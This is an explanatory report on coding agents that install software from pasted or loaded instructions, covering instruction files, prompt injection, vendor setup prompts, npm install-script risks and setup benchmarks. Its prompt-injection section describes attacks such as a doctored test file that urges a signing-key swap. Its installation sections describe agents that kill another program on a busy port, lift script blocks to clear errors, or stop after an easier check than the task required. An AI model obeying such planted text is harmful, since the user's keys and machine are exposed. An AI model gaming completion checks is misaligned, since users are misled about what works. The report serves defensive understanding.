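# Coding agents that install and run software from pasted instructions: setup, unattended work and the risks on personal machines

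## How a coding agent works and where its instructions come from

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read and edit files and run commands on a computer. Three widely used ones are Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic; Codex, from OpenAI; and Cursor, a code editor with an agent built in. Programmers mostly use them to write and repair software, but the agents can also do other jobs. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes the product as able to help with anything a person can do from the command line, the text window used to type commands to a computer. That includes installing programs. A user can copy a block of setup text from a web page, paste it into the agent, and leave it to download, build and start the program.

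This saves a lot of tedious work, but text a stranger wrote can become commands on a personal machine within seconds. The risk depends partly on how the agent turns text into commands and partly on what other text it reads without anyone pasting it.

### The agent loop

A language model by itself only produces text. An ordinary program around it, which engineers call the harness, does the acting. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, goes through the cycle for Codex, and the other products work in much the same way:

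1. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request.
2. It sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a message for the user or a tool call, such as a request to run `ls` (the command that lists a folder's files).
3. If the model has returned a tool call, the harness carries it out and appends the output to the prompt.
4. The harness sends the longer prompt back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call in it.

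Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026) write the loop more compactly in *Authority Is Not a String*. The model reads the context $ctx$, which is the running transcript, and produces a proposal $(t, \mathbf{a})$ to call tool $t$ with arguments $\mathbf{a}$. The harness executes the proposal, obtains an observation $o$, and appends it to the transcript, so the next context is $ctx \cdot o$. The update is the same whether $o$ is a list of the user's own files or a web page written by a stranger.

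A single request can lead to many tool calls. In Anthropic's example, a user types "fix the failing tests". The agent might then run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read and edit them, and run the tests again, with each result shaping the next step. Bolin says a single turn, from the user's message to the agent's final reply, could include hundreds of tool calls.

Long jobs fill the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Codex and Claude Code then replace the older part of the transcript with something shorter. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation can get lost in the process, and advises users to put lasting rules in CLAUDE.md, a file that Claude Code re-reads from disk after shortening the transcript. So during a long installation, the agent may lose a restriction the user typed at the start, such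 as "leave my photo folder alone", but still have the instructions in the project's CLAUDE.md.

### What running "as the user" means

Operating systems generally attach permissions to accounts, so a program that a user starts can do what that user's account can do. Any program it starts can do the same. Anthropic says of Claude, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too."

On a company server the account may be a narrow one. On a personal laptop it covers nearly everything the owner has:

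- documents and photographs;
- the browser's profile folder, including the session cookies that keep the owner logged in to mail or a bank;
- SSH keys, which open connections to other computers;
- API keys, which let whoever holds them use paid services at the owner's expense;
- saved credentials for cloud accounts.

Most of this sits in the user's own home folder, so reading it doesn't require an administrator password. Some systems add further restrictions. macOS, for example, requires the user's approval before a terminal program first opens the Documents folder, but that approval also covers anything run in that terminal later.

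Bouras and colleagues sort the effects of an agent's tools into reading files, writing files and executing commands. Executing commands is by far the broadest category, since an unrestricted command can contact the network, read secrets or install packages. Anthropic's list of what Claude Code can access shows the same difference in breadth. It includes files in the project folder, files elsewhere with the user's permission, and any terminal command the user could run.

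Two mechanisms can stop a proposal before it does harm. A permission prompt lets the user allow or refuse one tool call before the harness runs it. Its value depends on whether the user reads the command and understands what it will do. A sandbox is a set of limits that the operating system or a virtual machine enforces on what a program can read, change or contact. These limits apply regardless of what text the model has read, as long as the action runs inside the sandbox.

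Codex has a separate setting for each mechanism, as OpenAI explains in its advice to new users. According to OpenAI's *Codex* documentation, by default network access is off and the sandbox typically confines the agent to the current workspace. Recent versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in auto mode, in which a second model, rather than the user, allows or blocks risky calls.

Defaults like these have limits that a newcomer may not expect. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox covers only Codex's own command-running tool, not MCP servers, which are add-on programs or web services that give an agent extra tools. Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model*, a guide for Codex users, warns that as of April 2026 the agent could read almost anything on the computer, however the user had configured it. This is one institution's experience with software that changes weekly, and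 a command that can read a key still cannot send it anywhere while the network is off. But an agent described as "confined to the workspace" may still be able to read the rest of the disk.

### Three routes into the context

Text reaches the model in three ways. The user types or pastes a message. The harness automatically loads instruction files, usually before the model has done anything. During the task, the agent also fetches source code, README files, web pages, command output and replies from MCP servers.

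The harness labels what it puts in the prompt. Bolin explains that every item in Codex's initial prompt has a role, and that the roles rank in the order system, developer, user, assistant. Codex gathers the instruction files into a message with the role "user", the same role as the words the person types. According to Anthropic, Claude Code also sends the content of CLAUDE.md as a user message, after the system prompt.

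Bouras and colleagues, by contrast, trust the user's request, the system prompt that the developer configured and the user's private settings. They treat everything from the project folder or a command's output as untrusted, including automatically loaded instruction files, because anyone who contributes to the project can change those files. Both views make sense when users work on their own code and wrote the instruction file themselves. The difference matters when the folder is a fresh download, because the harness then gives a stranger's file the same role as the user's request.

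The most common shared format for such files is AGENTS.md. The format's own site, AGENTS.md, describes it as a "README for agents" and counts more than 60,000 open-source projects that use it. The file is plain text with no required structure. A small one, modelled on the site's sample, might read:

```
# Photo sorter
- Install dependencies with `pnpm install`
- Start the app with `pnpm dev`
- Run `pnpm test` after every change
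- Store imported photos in `data/`
```

Suppose a user downloads this project, opens an agent in its folder and types "get this running", without naming any commands. The harness has already put the five lines into the context. The model will probably look at the folder first and then propose `pnpm install`, which downloads the packages that the project lists and the packages those depend on, easily several hundred in all. It will then propose `pnpm dev`, which starts the program, and `pnpm test` if it has edited a file to fix a failure.

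The five lines also don't show what the commands will do. `pnpm dev` runs whatever the project's `package.json` file defines under the name "dev", which could be anything. Bouras and colleagues similarly point out that a permitted test command executes the project's own code. Someone who reads AGENTS.md carefully and finds it harmless therefore still hasn't checked the code that its commands run.

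A skill is a packaged set of instructions, sometimes with scripts, whose main file is named SKILL.md. OpenAI's *Customization* page recommends skills for repeatable workflows. Claude Code automatically shows the model a short description of each skill at the start of a session and loads the full text only when the skill is used. For Codex, a third-party overview titled *OpenAI Codex* lists three places for skills: `.agents/skills/` inside a project, the same path in the user's home folder, and `/etc/codex/skills/` for administrators. The project location matters most here because those skills are downloaded with the project.

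### Which files load, and which one wins

The three products differ more than their shared file names suggest.

| Agent | Instruction files | Where it looks | In a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | `CLAUDE.md`, `CLAUDE.local.md`, files in `.claude/rules/`; `AGENTS.md` if the project has no `CLAUDE.md` | An organisation-wide folder, `~/.claude/`, the working folder and every folder above it; subfolders once the agent works there | No fixed winner |
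| Codex | `AGENTS.override.md`, or else `AGENTS.md` | `~/.codex/`, then each folder from the project's root down to the working folder | The file closest to the working folder |
| Cursor | Rule files in `.cursor/rules/`, `AGENTS.md`, `CLAUDE.md`, plus user and team rules | The project and its subfolders, the user's settings, the team's dashboard | Team rules, then project rules, then user rules |

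(The sign `~` stands for the user's home folder.)

Claude Code joins all the instruction files it finds into one text, ordered from the broadest scope to the narrowest. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* gives the order as organisation, user, project and finally the user's private notes on that project. A later instruction does not necessarily override an earlier one, so Anthropic advises removing contradictions, because the model "may pick one arbitrarily". A CLAUDE.md file can also import other files by naming their paths, and those can import more, up to four steps deep. The first time such a chain leads outside the working folder, Claude Code shows the user a list of the files and asks for approval. Anthropic explains that other people may have committed the file that does the importing.

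In June 2026, Anthropic's documentation still said that Claude Code did not read AGENTS.md. Version 2.1.277 added support, according to an announcement of 18 September 2026 reproduced in *I don't want AGENTS.md* (Sarajčić, 2026). By default, Claude Code now reads AGENTS.md when it finds no CLAUDE.md or CLAUDE.local.md in the working folder or any folder above it. A personal `~/.claude/CLAUDE.md` does not count for this check, so a user with their own rules there still gets the project's AGENTS.md as well. The "Project instructions" setting can make Claude Code read both files or only CLAUDE.md. In an interactive session, Claude Code shows a line naming the AGENTS.md it has loaded, which is worth looking for after opening an unfamiliar folder.

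According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, Codex first reads one global instruction file, then finds the project's root, normally the top folder of a Git repository (a folder whose history the version-control program Git records). It then reads at most one file from each folder on the path from the root down to the working folder, with later text overriding earlier text. Codex stops adding files once their combined size reaches 32 KiB, so an oversized file at the root can prevent it from including files closer to the working folder, which would otherwise take precedence.

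The search also ends at the working folder, so by OpenAI's account a session that starts at the root does not automatically load an AGENTS.md further down. Documentation of the AGENTS.md format hosted by Mintlify gives a slightly different rule for Codex, in which the file nearest to the code being edited takes precedence. OpenAI's account is the better guide to what Codex loads.

These search rules determine how far away a stray file can be and still affect an agent. Where there is no project root, Codex checks only the current folder. Claude Code also checks every folder above it, so a file in Downloads also affects sessions in its subfolders. In *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten*, Cornelißen (2026) reports on an AGENTS.md in a Downloads folder that led an agent to try to install a malicious package.

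Cursor has the most elaborate scheme. Its *Rules* documentation lists four ways a project rule can apply: always, when the agent judges the rule's description relevant, when a matching file is in use, or when the user mentions the rule by name. AGENTS.md files apply unconditionally in their own folder and its subfolders, and the more specific file takes precedence. Cursor can also import rules from any GitHub repository the user can access and sync them into the project. A Cursor help article, also titled *Rules*, adds that Cursor reads CLAUDE.md too and always applies it.

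A project may contain both an AGENTS.md and a CLAUDE.md, with different setup commands in each. By default, Codex loads AGENTS.md, Claude Code loads CLAUDE.md and Cursor loads both. Sarajčić objects to the shared format because, he argues, agents with different jobs need different instructions, and a common file name does not make tools treat the file alike. His own product assigns instructions by role, so he has a stake in the argument, but the loading rules support his second point. A reviewer who declares a project safe after reading one file may not have read the instructions that another person's agent will load.

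Project instructions tend to take precedence over the user's standing instructions. In Codex, the project's file overrides the user's global one, and in Cursor, project rules come before user rules. Claude Code doesn't guarantee which takes precedence, but it places the project's text after the user's. This order makes sense for a team, where shared conventions should override personal taste, but it is the wrong order for someone trying out a stranger's software, because a line in the download can override a standing preference such as "ask me before installing anything". However, according to the AGENTS.md documentation, what the user types in the chat overrides the file.

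However, these rankings are all ways of arranging text for a model to read. Anthropic describes CLAUDE.md as "context, not enforced configuration" and directs users who need to firmly block an action to settings that the harness enforces. Cursor also warns teams that "AI guidance should not be your only security control."

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack that places instructions in material the agent reads, so that the agent does what the attacker wants. Researchers call the attack indirect when the instructions are in something the agent loads or fetches, such as a README, a code comment, a skill or a command's output. The attacker only has to put text where the agent will read it, and doesn't need access to the machine or direct contact with the agent.

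Older software had a related problem that programmers largely know how to fix. A website that pastes a visitor's name into a database command may execute database code that the visitor types instead of a name. The fix is to send the command and the data separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. A language model has no separate channel for data. The system prompt, the user's request, AGENTS.md, command output and the labels marking their roles all reach it as one sequence of tokens, which are small units of text. Developers train models to give some roles more weight and to be wary of instructions in fetched material. This helps, but the model still makes what Bouras and colleagues call a probabilistic decision about whether a piece of text is an instruction, and that decision is sometimes wrong.

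Better labels would not remove the difficulty, because a useful agent has to act on some of what it finds. An error message that recommends installing a missing package is data, but it is also good advice, and so is a README that lists setup steps. An agent that ignored every instruction outside the user's own message could hardly install anything. Helpful and hostile instructions differ in who wrote them and why, and the text may not show either. Bouras and colleagues give the example of a doctored test file that prints an official-looking notice that a signing key has changed and the build will work again once the agent replaces the old key with the one supplied. The new key belongs to the attacker. The notice contains no suspicious command, and the agent would be editing an ordinary source file.

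A coding agent fits what security researchers have long called a confused deputy, a program that holds authority on behalf of one party and uses it for another. The harness has the user's privileges, and the model chooses which files and commands they apply to after reading text from many different people.

Bouras and colleagues put the user's request on the trusted side of their trust boundary, which is reasonable as long as the user wrote it. Setup text that the user copies from a web page and pastes into the request gets the same trust. It has the user's role and, under the AGENTS.md convention, takes priority over the project's own files. Unless the user mentions where the text came from, the model may have no way to tell that somebody else wrote it.

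## How software gets installed from a pasted instruction

Some software companies now write setup instructions for people to paste into coding agents. These instructions are good evidence of what the companies want an agent to do, since they contain the exact commands and sometimes the message the agent should give the user at the end. They contain no figures on how often the installations work or go wrong.

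### The install.md format

In January 2026 Mintlify, a company that hosts software documentation, proposed a standard file for this purpose, install.md. Ryaboy, in *install.md*, argues that agents need a task put to them as a direct request, while people can work from looser prose. The developer publishes the file on the project's website and the user pastes it into an agent. For an invented program like the photo sorter above, a short version might read:

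```
# photo-sorter
> Sorts a photo library in the browser

I want you to install Photo Sorter for me. Do every step yourself.

OBJECTIVE: Build Photo Sorter and run it on this computer.
DONE WHEN: The app opens at localhost:3000.

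## TODO
- [ ] Clone the repository
- [ ] Install the dependencies
- [ ] Build the app
- [ ] Start the local server
- [ ] Fix any errors along the way

EXECUTE NOW: Complete the list above.
```

The sentence beginning "I want you to" turns a page of documentation into a request. OBJECTIVE is the result the developer wants, and DONE WHEN is a check the agent can use to tell whether it has finished. The TODO list helps the agent track its progress. In a full file, detailed sections with commands follow the list, and EXECUTE NOW at the end tells the agent to start. The specification for the format, Mintlify's *The /install.md file* (2026), requires only the heading with the program's name.

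Mintlify generates the file automatically for most developers on its platform. It looks for pages with words such as "install" or "quickstart" in their titles or paths, extracts the commands and rewrites the steps as direct instructions. It also removes troubleshooting sections, which is an odd choice because Ryaboy presents knowledge of edge cases as one of the format's strengths, and an agent needs that knowledge most when a step fails.

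Instead of pasting the file, users could send it straight from the web to the agent with `curl <address> | claude`. The `curl` command downloads the file, and the vertical bar (a "pipe") passes it to Claude Code as input. Ryaboy argues that users can review an install.md file before anything runs, but with the piped command they can do so only if they open the page first.

Mintlify dropped the install.md format on 21 January, within days of announcing it. Ryaboy wrote that it had seen little adoption and that skills had more momentum. The replacement, skill.md, covers both how to install a product and how to use it. An agent follows an install.md file once, but a skill stays in the agent's folder and can affect its work months later. Mintlify also makes skills available through a product's MCP server, so an agent that connects to the server can use the skill without installing it separately.

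### Cloudflare's setup prompt, command by command

Companies kept publishing setup prompts in their own formats. Cloudflare, which hosts and protects many websites, has one that prepares an agent to build on its platform. At the top, Cloudflare calls the text official and the commands validated. It tells the agent to run every command itself and adds, "Do not ask the user to run any of these commands." The agent then follows the section for its own product.

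The Claude Code section installs a plugin, a package that can add skills, MCP servers and hooks (commands that run automatically at set moments). Plugins come from catalogues called marketplaces. The other agents get the skills and servers separately.

| Command | What it does | What remains after the session |
|---|---|---|
| `claude plugin marketplace add cloudflare/skills` | Registers a GitHub repository as a plugin catalogue | The catalogue, in the user's settings |
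| `claude plugin install cloudflare@cloudflare` | Installs eight skills and registers five MCP servers | The plugin, switched on in every project on the machine |
| `npx -y skills add cloudflare/skills --skill '*' --yes --global` | Downloads and runs an installer, which fetches all the skills | The skills, in the user's home folder |
| `codex mcp add` (five times, one server each) | Registers remote MCP servers with Codex | Entries in `~/.codex/config.toml` |
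| `codex mcp login cloudflare` | Opens a login in the browser | A saved login to the user's Cloudflare account |

Cloudflare also has a guide for Claude Code users with nearly the same two plugin commands, but a person types them inside Claude Code, in the form `/plugin install`. According to Anthropic, this form opens a pane before installing anything. The pane can list the skills, hooks and servers the plugin will add, and it lets the user choose whether to enable the plugin everywhere or only in one project. The command in the agent's prompt skips the pane and uses the widest setting available to an individual user. Claude Code may still show a permission prompt for that command, but the user then sees one line of text instead of a list of the plugin's contents.

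The `npx` command in Cloudflare's prompt also runs code from the web-hosting company Vercel, which a user might not expect. `npx` downloads a program from npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages, and starts it immediately. Here that program is Vercel's `skills`, so Vercel's code is the first new code to run. The `-y` flag makes npx download the program without asking for confirmation. According to Vercel's *skills* documentation, `--yes` then skips all the installer's confirmation prompts, and `--global` makes the skills available in all projects. Vercel's tool can also load a skill from a temporary folder for a single session, which would suit someone who only wants to try it, but Cloudflare's prompt doesn't use that option.

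The Codex entries last just as long. OpenAI's *Model Context Protocol* page says the command-line version and the editor extension share `config.toml`, so servers that an agent adds in one also appear in the other. For Cursor and several other agents, Cloudflare supplies lines for the agent to write into a configuration file, which has the same effect.

Of all these changes, the login grants the most access. It uses OAuth, which lets the user approve access in a browser without giving the agent a password. Cloudflare lets the user choose which permissions to grant, and in Claude Code the request appears the first time the agent calls a Cloudflare tool. The main server covers more than 2,500 operations, including changes to a site's address records and firewall, through only two tools, `search` and `execute`. The agent writes a short program and passes it to `execute`, so a user who tells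 the agent to stop asking about `execute` has approved every operation that the login permits. The connection also remains available during later, unrelated tasks, including when the agent reads a web page that contains malicious instructions. According to OpenAI's sample configuration, Codex saves such logins in the system's keyring or in a file and by default chooses between them automatically.

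Some of what the prompt installs can change later without any action on the user's machine. Red Hat's *Securing Claude Code plug-ins* (2026), a guide for plugin developers, warns that the operator of a remote MCP server can change what it returns at any time, with no new version for anyone to review. According to Anthropic's *Plugins reference*, a plugin's servers start automatically once the user enables the plugin. Anthropic reviews connectors before listing them in its own directory but does not audit the security of any MCP server.

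Red Hat also warns about hooks, which can run shell commands at the start of every session before the user has typed anything. Cloudflare describes its plugin as skills and servers and mentions no hooks. But Red Hat considers malicious instructions in a plugin's skill files the most dangerous route of attack, with no automated defence. Anthropic pins each plugin in its community marketplace to a specific revision, so Red Hat's statement that plugin updates have no version pinning is too broad. Anthropic also leaves automatic updates off by default for third-party marketplaces such as Cloudflare's. An installed copy therefore normally stays the same until someone updates it, but someone who pastes the same prompt a month later may get different contents.

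Cloudflare's prompt ends with an instruction to show the user a box with ticks beside "Skills" and "MCPs". The prompt includes no step to check that either is working, so the ticks depend on how well the agent read the output of earlier commands. The user can check by running `claude plugin list`. The prompt also has no instructions for removing anything.

Checking that an installation works can have side effects. Tiro, a notes service, publishes a prompt that installs its command-line program, opens a browser login and then lists three of the user's notes to show that the connection works. This is a better test than just marking the step as done, but it also puts information from the user's notes into the agent's context.

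### From download to running program

Cloudflare's prompt mostly extends the agent, whereas installing an ordinary program exposes the machine to much more of other people's code, at several moments. Suppose a user pastes the Photo Sorter file above into an agent on a personal laptop.

The agent begins with `git clone`, which copies the project's files to the disk. Normally this doesn't run any of the project's code. But the agent will read the README, and a session opened in the new folder will load the project's instruction files. First AI Movers' *The Claude Code Threat Model* reports that in February 2026 the security company Check Point described flaws that let a project's settings make Claude Code run shell commands when a user opened the folder. Anthropic had fixed the flaws before Check Point published.

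The next step is `npm install`, which downloads the packages and is usually where a stranger's code first runs. An npm package can include install scripts, which are commands that run during installation, before anybody starts the program. For years npm ran these scripts for every package it downloaded. Nesbitt (2026), in *npm's Defaults Are Bad*, points out that very few packages need them, and those that do mostly use them to compile parts written in C or C++. He describes how an attacker added a malicious dependency to a release of axios, a JavaScript package, so that the dependency's install script put a remote-control program on each machine that installed the release.

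npm version 12, released on 8 July 2026, closed much of this route. Under the rules in GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026), npm no longer runs a dependency's install scripts unless the project allows them. That is a substantial improvement, given that almost every worm and credential stealer on npm since late 2025 ran at install time, according to the security company Socket.

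The new rule protects someone who installs a stranger's project less than it protects a developer working on their own. It covers only dependencies, as Robert notes in a blog post on the release, so npm still runs Photo Sorter's own install scripts. The list of allowed packages is also in the project's `package.json`, so someone who clones the project gets the stranger's list instead of deciding for themselves which packages to allow.

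Many laptops will also have an older version of npm for some time. GitHub's *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available* (2026) explains that in those versions, even with install scripts ignored, a package fetched from a Git repository could include a settings file that made npm run a program chosen by the package's author. In February, GitHub added an option to refuse such packages, and it expected to make refusal the default in version 12.

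The third item on the list is the build, typically `npm run build`. Like `pnpm dev`, it runs whatever the project's author has defined under that name. The build tools are usually dependencies too, so packages whose install scripts npm blocked may still run during the build. Similarly, a Rust package can contain a `build.rs` file, which the package manager compiles and runs before it compiles the package itself, and installing a Python package from source can run its `setup.py`. Someone who reads only the application's main code can miss all of this.

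Then the agent starts the local server, and the app appears in the browser at `localhost:3000`, an address that refers to the user's own computer. The browser limits what the page can do, but the server is an ordinary program with all the user's privileges unless it runs in a sandbox. It can keep running after the agent has reported success. Any package that Photo Sorter loads now runs too, so blocking a malicious package's install script may have delayed its code by only a few minutes.

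An agent is most useful and least predictable when doing the last item, fixing errors. Mintlify's own worked example advises using another port (the number after the colon) if 3000 is already busy, but its DONE WHEN line requires the server to be available at port 3000. One agent might start the server at port 3333 and explain why. Another might stop whichever program is using port 3000, even if the user needs it, because this is the only way to meet the condition as written.

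Errors can also lead the agent to undo a protection. npm 12 blocks install scripts, including the automatic compiling of C and C++ code in packages, so an image-processing package might not work until someone allows its script with `npm approve-scripts`. GitHub intends this command for packages the user trusts, but an agent told to fix errors and carry on may run it just to clear the error. The agent may also install packages that neither the pasted text nor the project mentioned, including ones whose names it found in old documentation and whose owners nobody has checked.

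The installation meets its DONE WHEN condition if the page opens at the right address, so a version of Photo Sorter that also copied the user's SSH keys would still meet it.

### A vendor's text in the user's message

To the model, pasted setup text is part of the user's request, and Mintlify designed its format around this. According to its documentation, the opening of an install.md file "Frames the content as a user request to trigger autonomous execution." This has a legitimate purpose, since an agent given ordinary documentation may summarise it instead of installing anything. But the vendor wrote "I want you to install" in the user's voice, and nothing in the wording shows the model that the user didn't write it. Cloudflare's prompt makes its origin clearer to the model by naming Cloudflare as the author and referring to "the user" in the third person.

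Even when users know who wrote a prompt, it may install more than they meant to agree to. Someone who pastes Cloudflare's prompt presumably wants help with a website, but may not want every skill in the repository installed for every project, along with five servers and a login. Red Hat makes the same point about plugins, where a skill can call a command, which calls a script, which contacts a server. The user agreed to "an install" without approving each of these individually.

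With some prompts, the user may never see the instructions that the agent follows. squirrelscan's *Agent setup prompt*, for a tool that checks websites for faults, is a page that the agent fetches after the user pastes a shorter prompt. squirrelscan describes the page as instructions for a coding agent and sends human readers to a different one. The agent installs the program, audits the user's site, connects an MCP server and then edits the project's code to fix the faults it found. Because the agent fetches the page each time the prompt is used, squirrelscan or anyone who broke into its website could change these steps at any time without changing the text that the user pastes.

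Legitimate setup instructions can also look like an attack. Red Hat's warning signs for people who review skills include forceful words such as "always", steps described as required, and instructions to summarise actions instead of stating them. Red Hat also says attackers often hide instructions in setup sections because reviewers pay least attention there. Cloudflare's prompt, for example, gives the agent firm orders and ends with a scripted summary. Red Hat accepts that a legitimate skill can contain most of the warning signs and advises reviewers to ask whether the skill's purpose justifies them. This works well for catching a date-formatting skill that tries to read cloud passwords, but less well for an installer, which normally has to download programs, change settings and ask for logins.

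### Prose instructions and shell scripts

Long before coding agents, many programs could be installed with a single line, `curl <address> | bash`, which downloads a shell script (a file of commands) and runs it immediately. Security-minded programmers have long disliked this because few people read the script first. Supporters of install.md present it as an improvement, while critics say people are still running instructions they haven't read, now with a coding agent that is less reliable than bash.

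Mintlify argues that install scripts often run to hundreds of lines of conditions and workarounds, and that malicious intent is much harder to hide in plain English. Sébastien adds in *Markdown-based Installation (MD Scripts)* that an agent can work from the intention expressed in prose, adapting the steps to the machine and working through errors as they come up, whereas a script encodes only one path. He credits the idea to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Both also say that the user can approve each step.

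Critics mainly reply that a script does the same thing each time, so one competent person can audit it and everybody else can rely on the result. An agent interprets prose again on each run, so a successful installation on one machine is weaker evidence that the next will succeed. Supporters largely concede this. Mintlify says that shell commands "execute identically regardless of who runs them", and Sébastien lists non-determinism and the need to trust the model among the costs.

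Photo Sorter's file is easy to read, but like AGENTS.md, it contains none of the code that could do harm. A shell script that ran the same steps would have this problem too, so writing them in prose makes the installer clearer but not the software it installs. Ryaboy's claim that install.md has "no hidden behavior" holds at most for the instructions themselves.

Even a readable prompt can rely on a separate script. The first step in squirrelscan's prompt, for example, is to download a script and pipe it to `bash`. Ryaboy's proposal also explicitly allows install.md files to run existing scripts. A user who follows such a prompt still depends on a script that possibly nobody has read, and now also on the agent.

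The claim about adaptation is stronger. If the laptop has the wrong version of a tool, a simple script may stop, while an agent can often work out what is missing and install it. But choices that look equivalent can differ in safety. "Install the dependencies" doesn't specify a package manager, and Mintlify's example offers both npm and pnpm. pnpm has blocked dependencies' install scripts by default since January 2025, and since April 2026 it has also enforced a 24-hour waiting period by default, according to Robert. npm has offered such a delay since February 2026 but leaves it off by default. On a laptop with a current pnpm and an old npm, the install scripts would all run if the agent picked npm, but pnpm would block them. The app would open at `localhost:3000` either way, so the user would have no reason to notice the difference.

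Users can approve each step, but the published instructions discourage it. Mintlify's example tells the agent to carry out all the steps "autonomously", and recent versions of Claude Code start in auto mode, so a user who wants to approve each command has to change the setting first. Even then, one approval of `npm install` can cover hundreds of packages. Approval is more useful during repairs, because those commands aren't in the text the user pasted. For example, the user can decide whether to let the agent stop the program on port 3000, or whether to allow a blocked install script.

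Scripts can also be less repeatable than the critics claim. A command that downloads a script from a website runs whatever the site serves that day, so two people may not run the same copy. Even an unchanged script can fetch different code on each run if it contains `npm install` and the project doesn't fix the exact versions of its packages. Someone who has audited the script may therefore not have audited the code it later installs.

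Still, a user can save a script, compare it with the copy someone else checked, and know which commands it contains. Saving an install.md file preserves only the wording, and the agent may interpret that wording differently each time. This matters less when the instructions are specific. Cloudflare's two commands for Claude Code leave an agent almost nothing to interpret, so it would behave much like a script if nothing went wrong. The difference is greatest when something fails. A carefully written script stops and prints an error, while an agent told to finish the job tries something else that nobody could have audited in advance.

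One compromise is to keep an ordinary installer and give the agent a separate troubleshooting guide to use only if the installer fails. The usual steps would then be the same for everyone, and the user could review each proposed repair before the agent runs it. Asking an agent to check for anything suspicious before installation is also sensible, and works just as well on a saved shell script as on an install.md file.

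## What coding agents can do unattended

An agent left alone to install a program has to work out what the project needs, install it and fix whatever breaks. Researchers test this by giving agents unfamiliar repositories and checking the results automatically. Scores rose a lot between early 2025 and late 2026, but "success" can mean anything from code that compiles to a program that does its job.

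### Setting up an unfamiliar repository

Early agents mostly failed to set up software. *EnvBench* (Eliseeva, Kovrigin and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 329 Python repositories and 665 written in Java or Kotlin. An agent wrote a setup script for each repository, and the researchers ran it in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and programs. The best agent, using OpenAI's GPT-4o, set up 6.69% of the Python projects and 29.47% of the Java and Kotlin projects. The researchers had already removed every project that a simple fixed script could set up, so the remaining ones were harder than average. But the checks for success were lenient because they didn't start the program. A Python project passed if a code-analysis tool found no missing packages, and a Java or Kotlin project passed if it compiled, so some of the projects that passed might not have run.

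*SetupBench* (Arora, Jang and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) tested OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, on a bare Linux system. The agent set up between 38.9% and 57.4% of the repositories, depending on the model. An efficient person would have skipped between 38% and 89% of its actions. Some of its changes didn't last beyond the session, so a tool that worked for the agent could be missing when the user opened a new terminal.

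Li, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *HerAgent*, tested the same 54 repositories with GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, and a harness built for setup work. They report 90.7% success, but they count a repository if any of three attempts worked. Single rounds had success rates between 68.5% and 75.9%, and only 25 of the 54 repositories worked all three times. Someone who pastes setup instructions into an agent normally gets one attempt, so about 73% is the fairer number to compare with the 57.4% from 2025. Each task took 21 minutes on average and cost about $0.30. The best OpenHands run had cost about $10.

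Only 38.3% of the successful runs needed no repairs. In the rest, the agent ran commands that weren't in its original plan. Li and colleagues give an example from DataHub, a program with parts in several languages. In its seventh step, the agent installed the wrong version of Node, which runs JavaScript programs, but nothing failed until the fourteenth step, when it tested the user interface. An agent that looks only at the latest error may try one fix after another without fixing the real cause. HerAgent saves the state of its container after each stage, so it can return to a point before the mistake. A personal laptop usually has no such saved state, so the leftovers of failed repairs stay on the disk.

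Claude Code did about as well on harder projects with a cheap model. *Graph-Guided Repository Environment Construction* (Pan, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) tested it on 200 Python repositories, selected to favour ones that a screening agent couldn't set up within ten steps. Claude Code ran with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an inexpensive Chinese model, instead of one of Anthropic's own. For 71.5% of the repositories, it produced an environment in which the project's tests could load. When the researchers ran the tests, on average only 50.3% of each project's tests passed. Tests can load when a database or required setting is missing, then fail when they need it.

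Claude Code failed on 57 of the 200 repositories. In 22 of these cases, the instructions it left for rebuilding the environment didn't work. Pan and colleagues explain that the agent stopped once the tests loaded in the container it had been modifying, without checking that its instructions would produce the same result from scratch. This may not matter much to someone installing a single program until they want to move it to another computer or find out what the agent changed.

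*DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) is probably the test closest to installing on a real computer, because it prohibited ready-made containers. For each task, the agent received a research paper, its code and a fresh virtual machine, and had 10 to 60 minutes. A hidden check then ran a small version of an experiment from the paper. GPT-5.3-Codex, the best of five models, passed 51.0% of the 51 tasks, and GPT-5.4-Mini passed 7.8%. These installations were unusually hard. Twenty-two needed a graphics processor, and five required the agent to build its own Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

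In 102 of 181 failures, the agent stopped by itself, often after checking something easier than the task required, such as whether a library loads without an error when the task was to train a model with it. An agent could just as easily pass Photo Sorter's DONE WHEN check without importing a photo.

Low scores can also reflect how little work an agent did. Cheng, Low and colleagues (2026) found in *EnvAgent* that Codex and Claude Code built only 20 to 28 of 54 environments, while their own system built 36 to 49 with the same models. They deliberately chose older, cheaper models, but Codex and Claude Code also produced only 200 to 300 tokens of output per task, about enough for one short setup file, and finished in under a minute and a half on average. The other system spent between 11 and 43 minutes building, testing and repairing. The comparison therefore shows the value of persistence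 more than the limits of either product.

*FDE-Bench* (Ding, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 136 tasks in which the agent configures web services to run reliably. The models completed between 52.9% and 75.0% of the tasks. In a side study of 25 tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 completed 72% alone and 92% when an engineer directed it, a difference of five tasks. This suggests that human direction helps, but the result comes from one engineer, who may be better or worse at this than most users.

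*EnvPilot* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also reported a 75% success rate with one attempt per project, using freely available models on 112 projects in nine programming languages. Good agents therefore succeeded about three times in four across several quite different evaluations. None of these evaluations measured the strongest models of late 2026, which would probably do better. Pan and colleagues used Claude Code with the much stronger Claude Opus 5 to establish how many tests each project should have, but they don't give its success rate for a single attempt.

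### Whether instruction files help

An AGENTS.md file could save an agent some of this trial and error by listing the right commands. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) found an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file in 6,006 of 22,854 popular, active repositories, or 26.3%. Of the 2,388 projects with both, only 598 have separate content in each. In most of the others, one file points to the other, so different agents usually get the same guidance.

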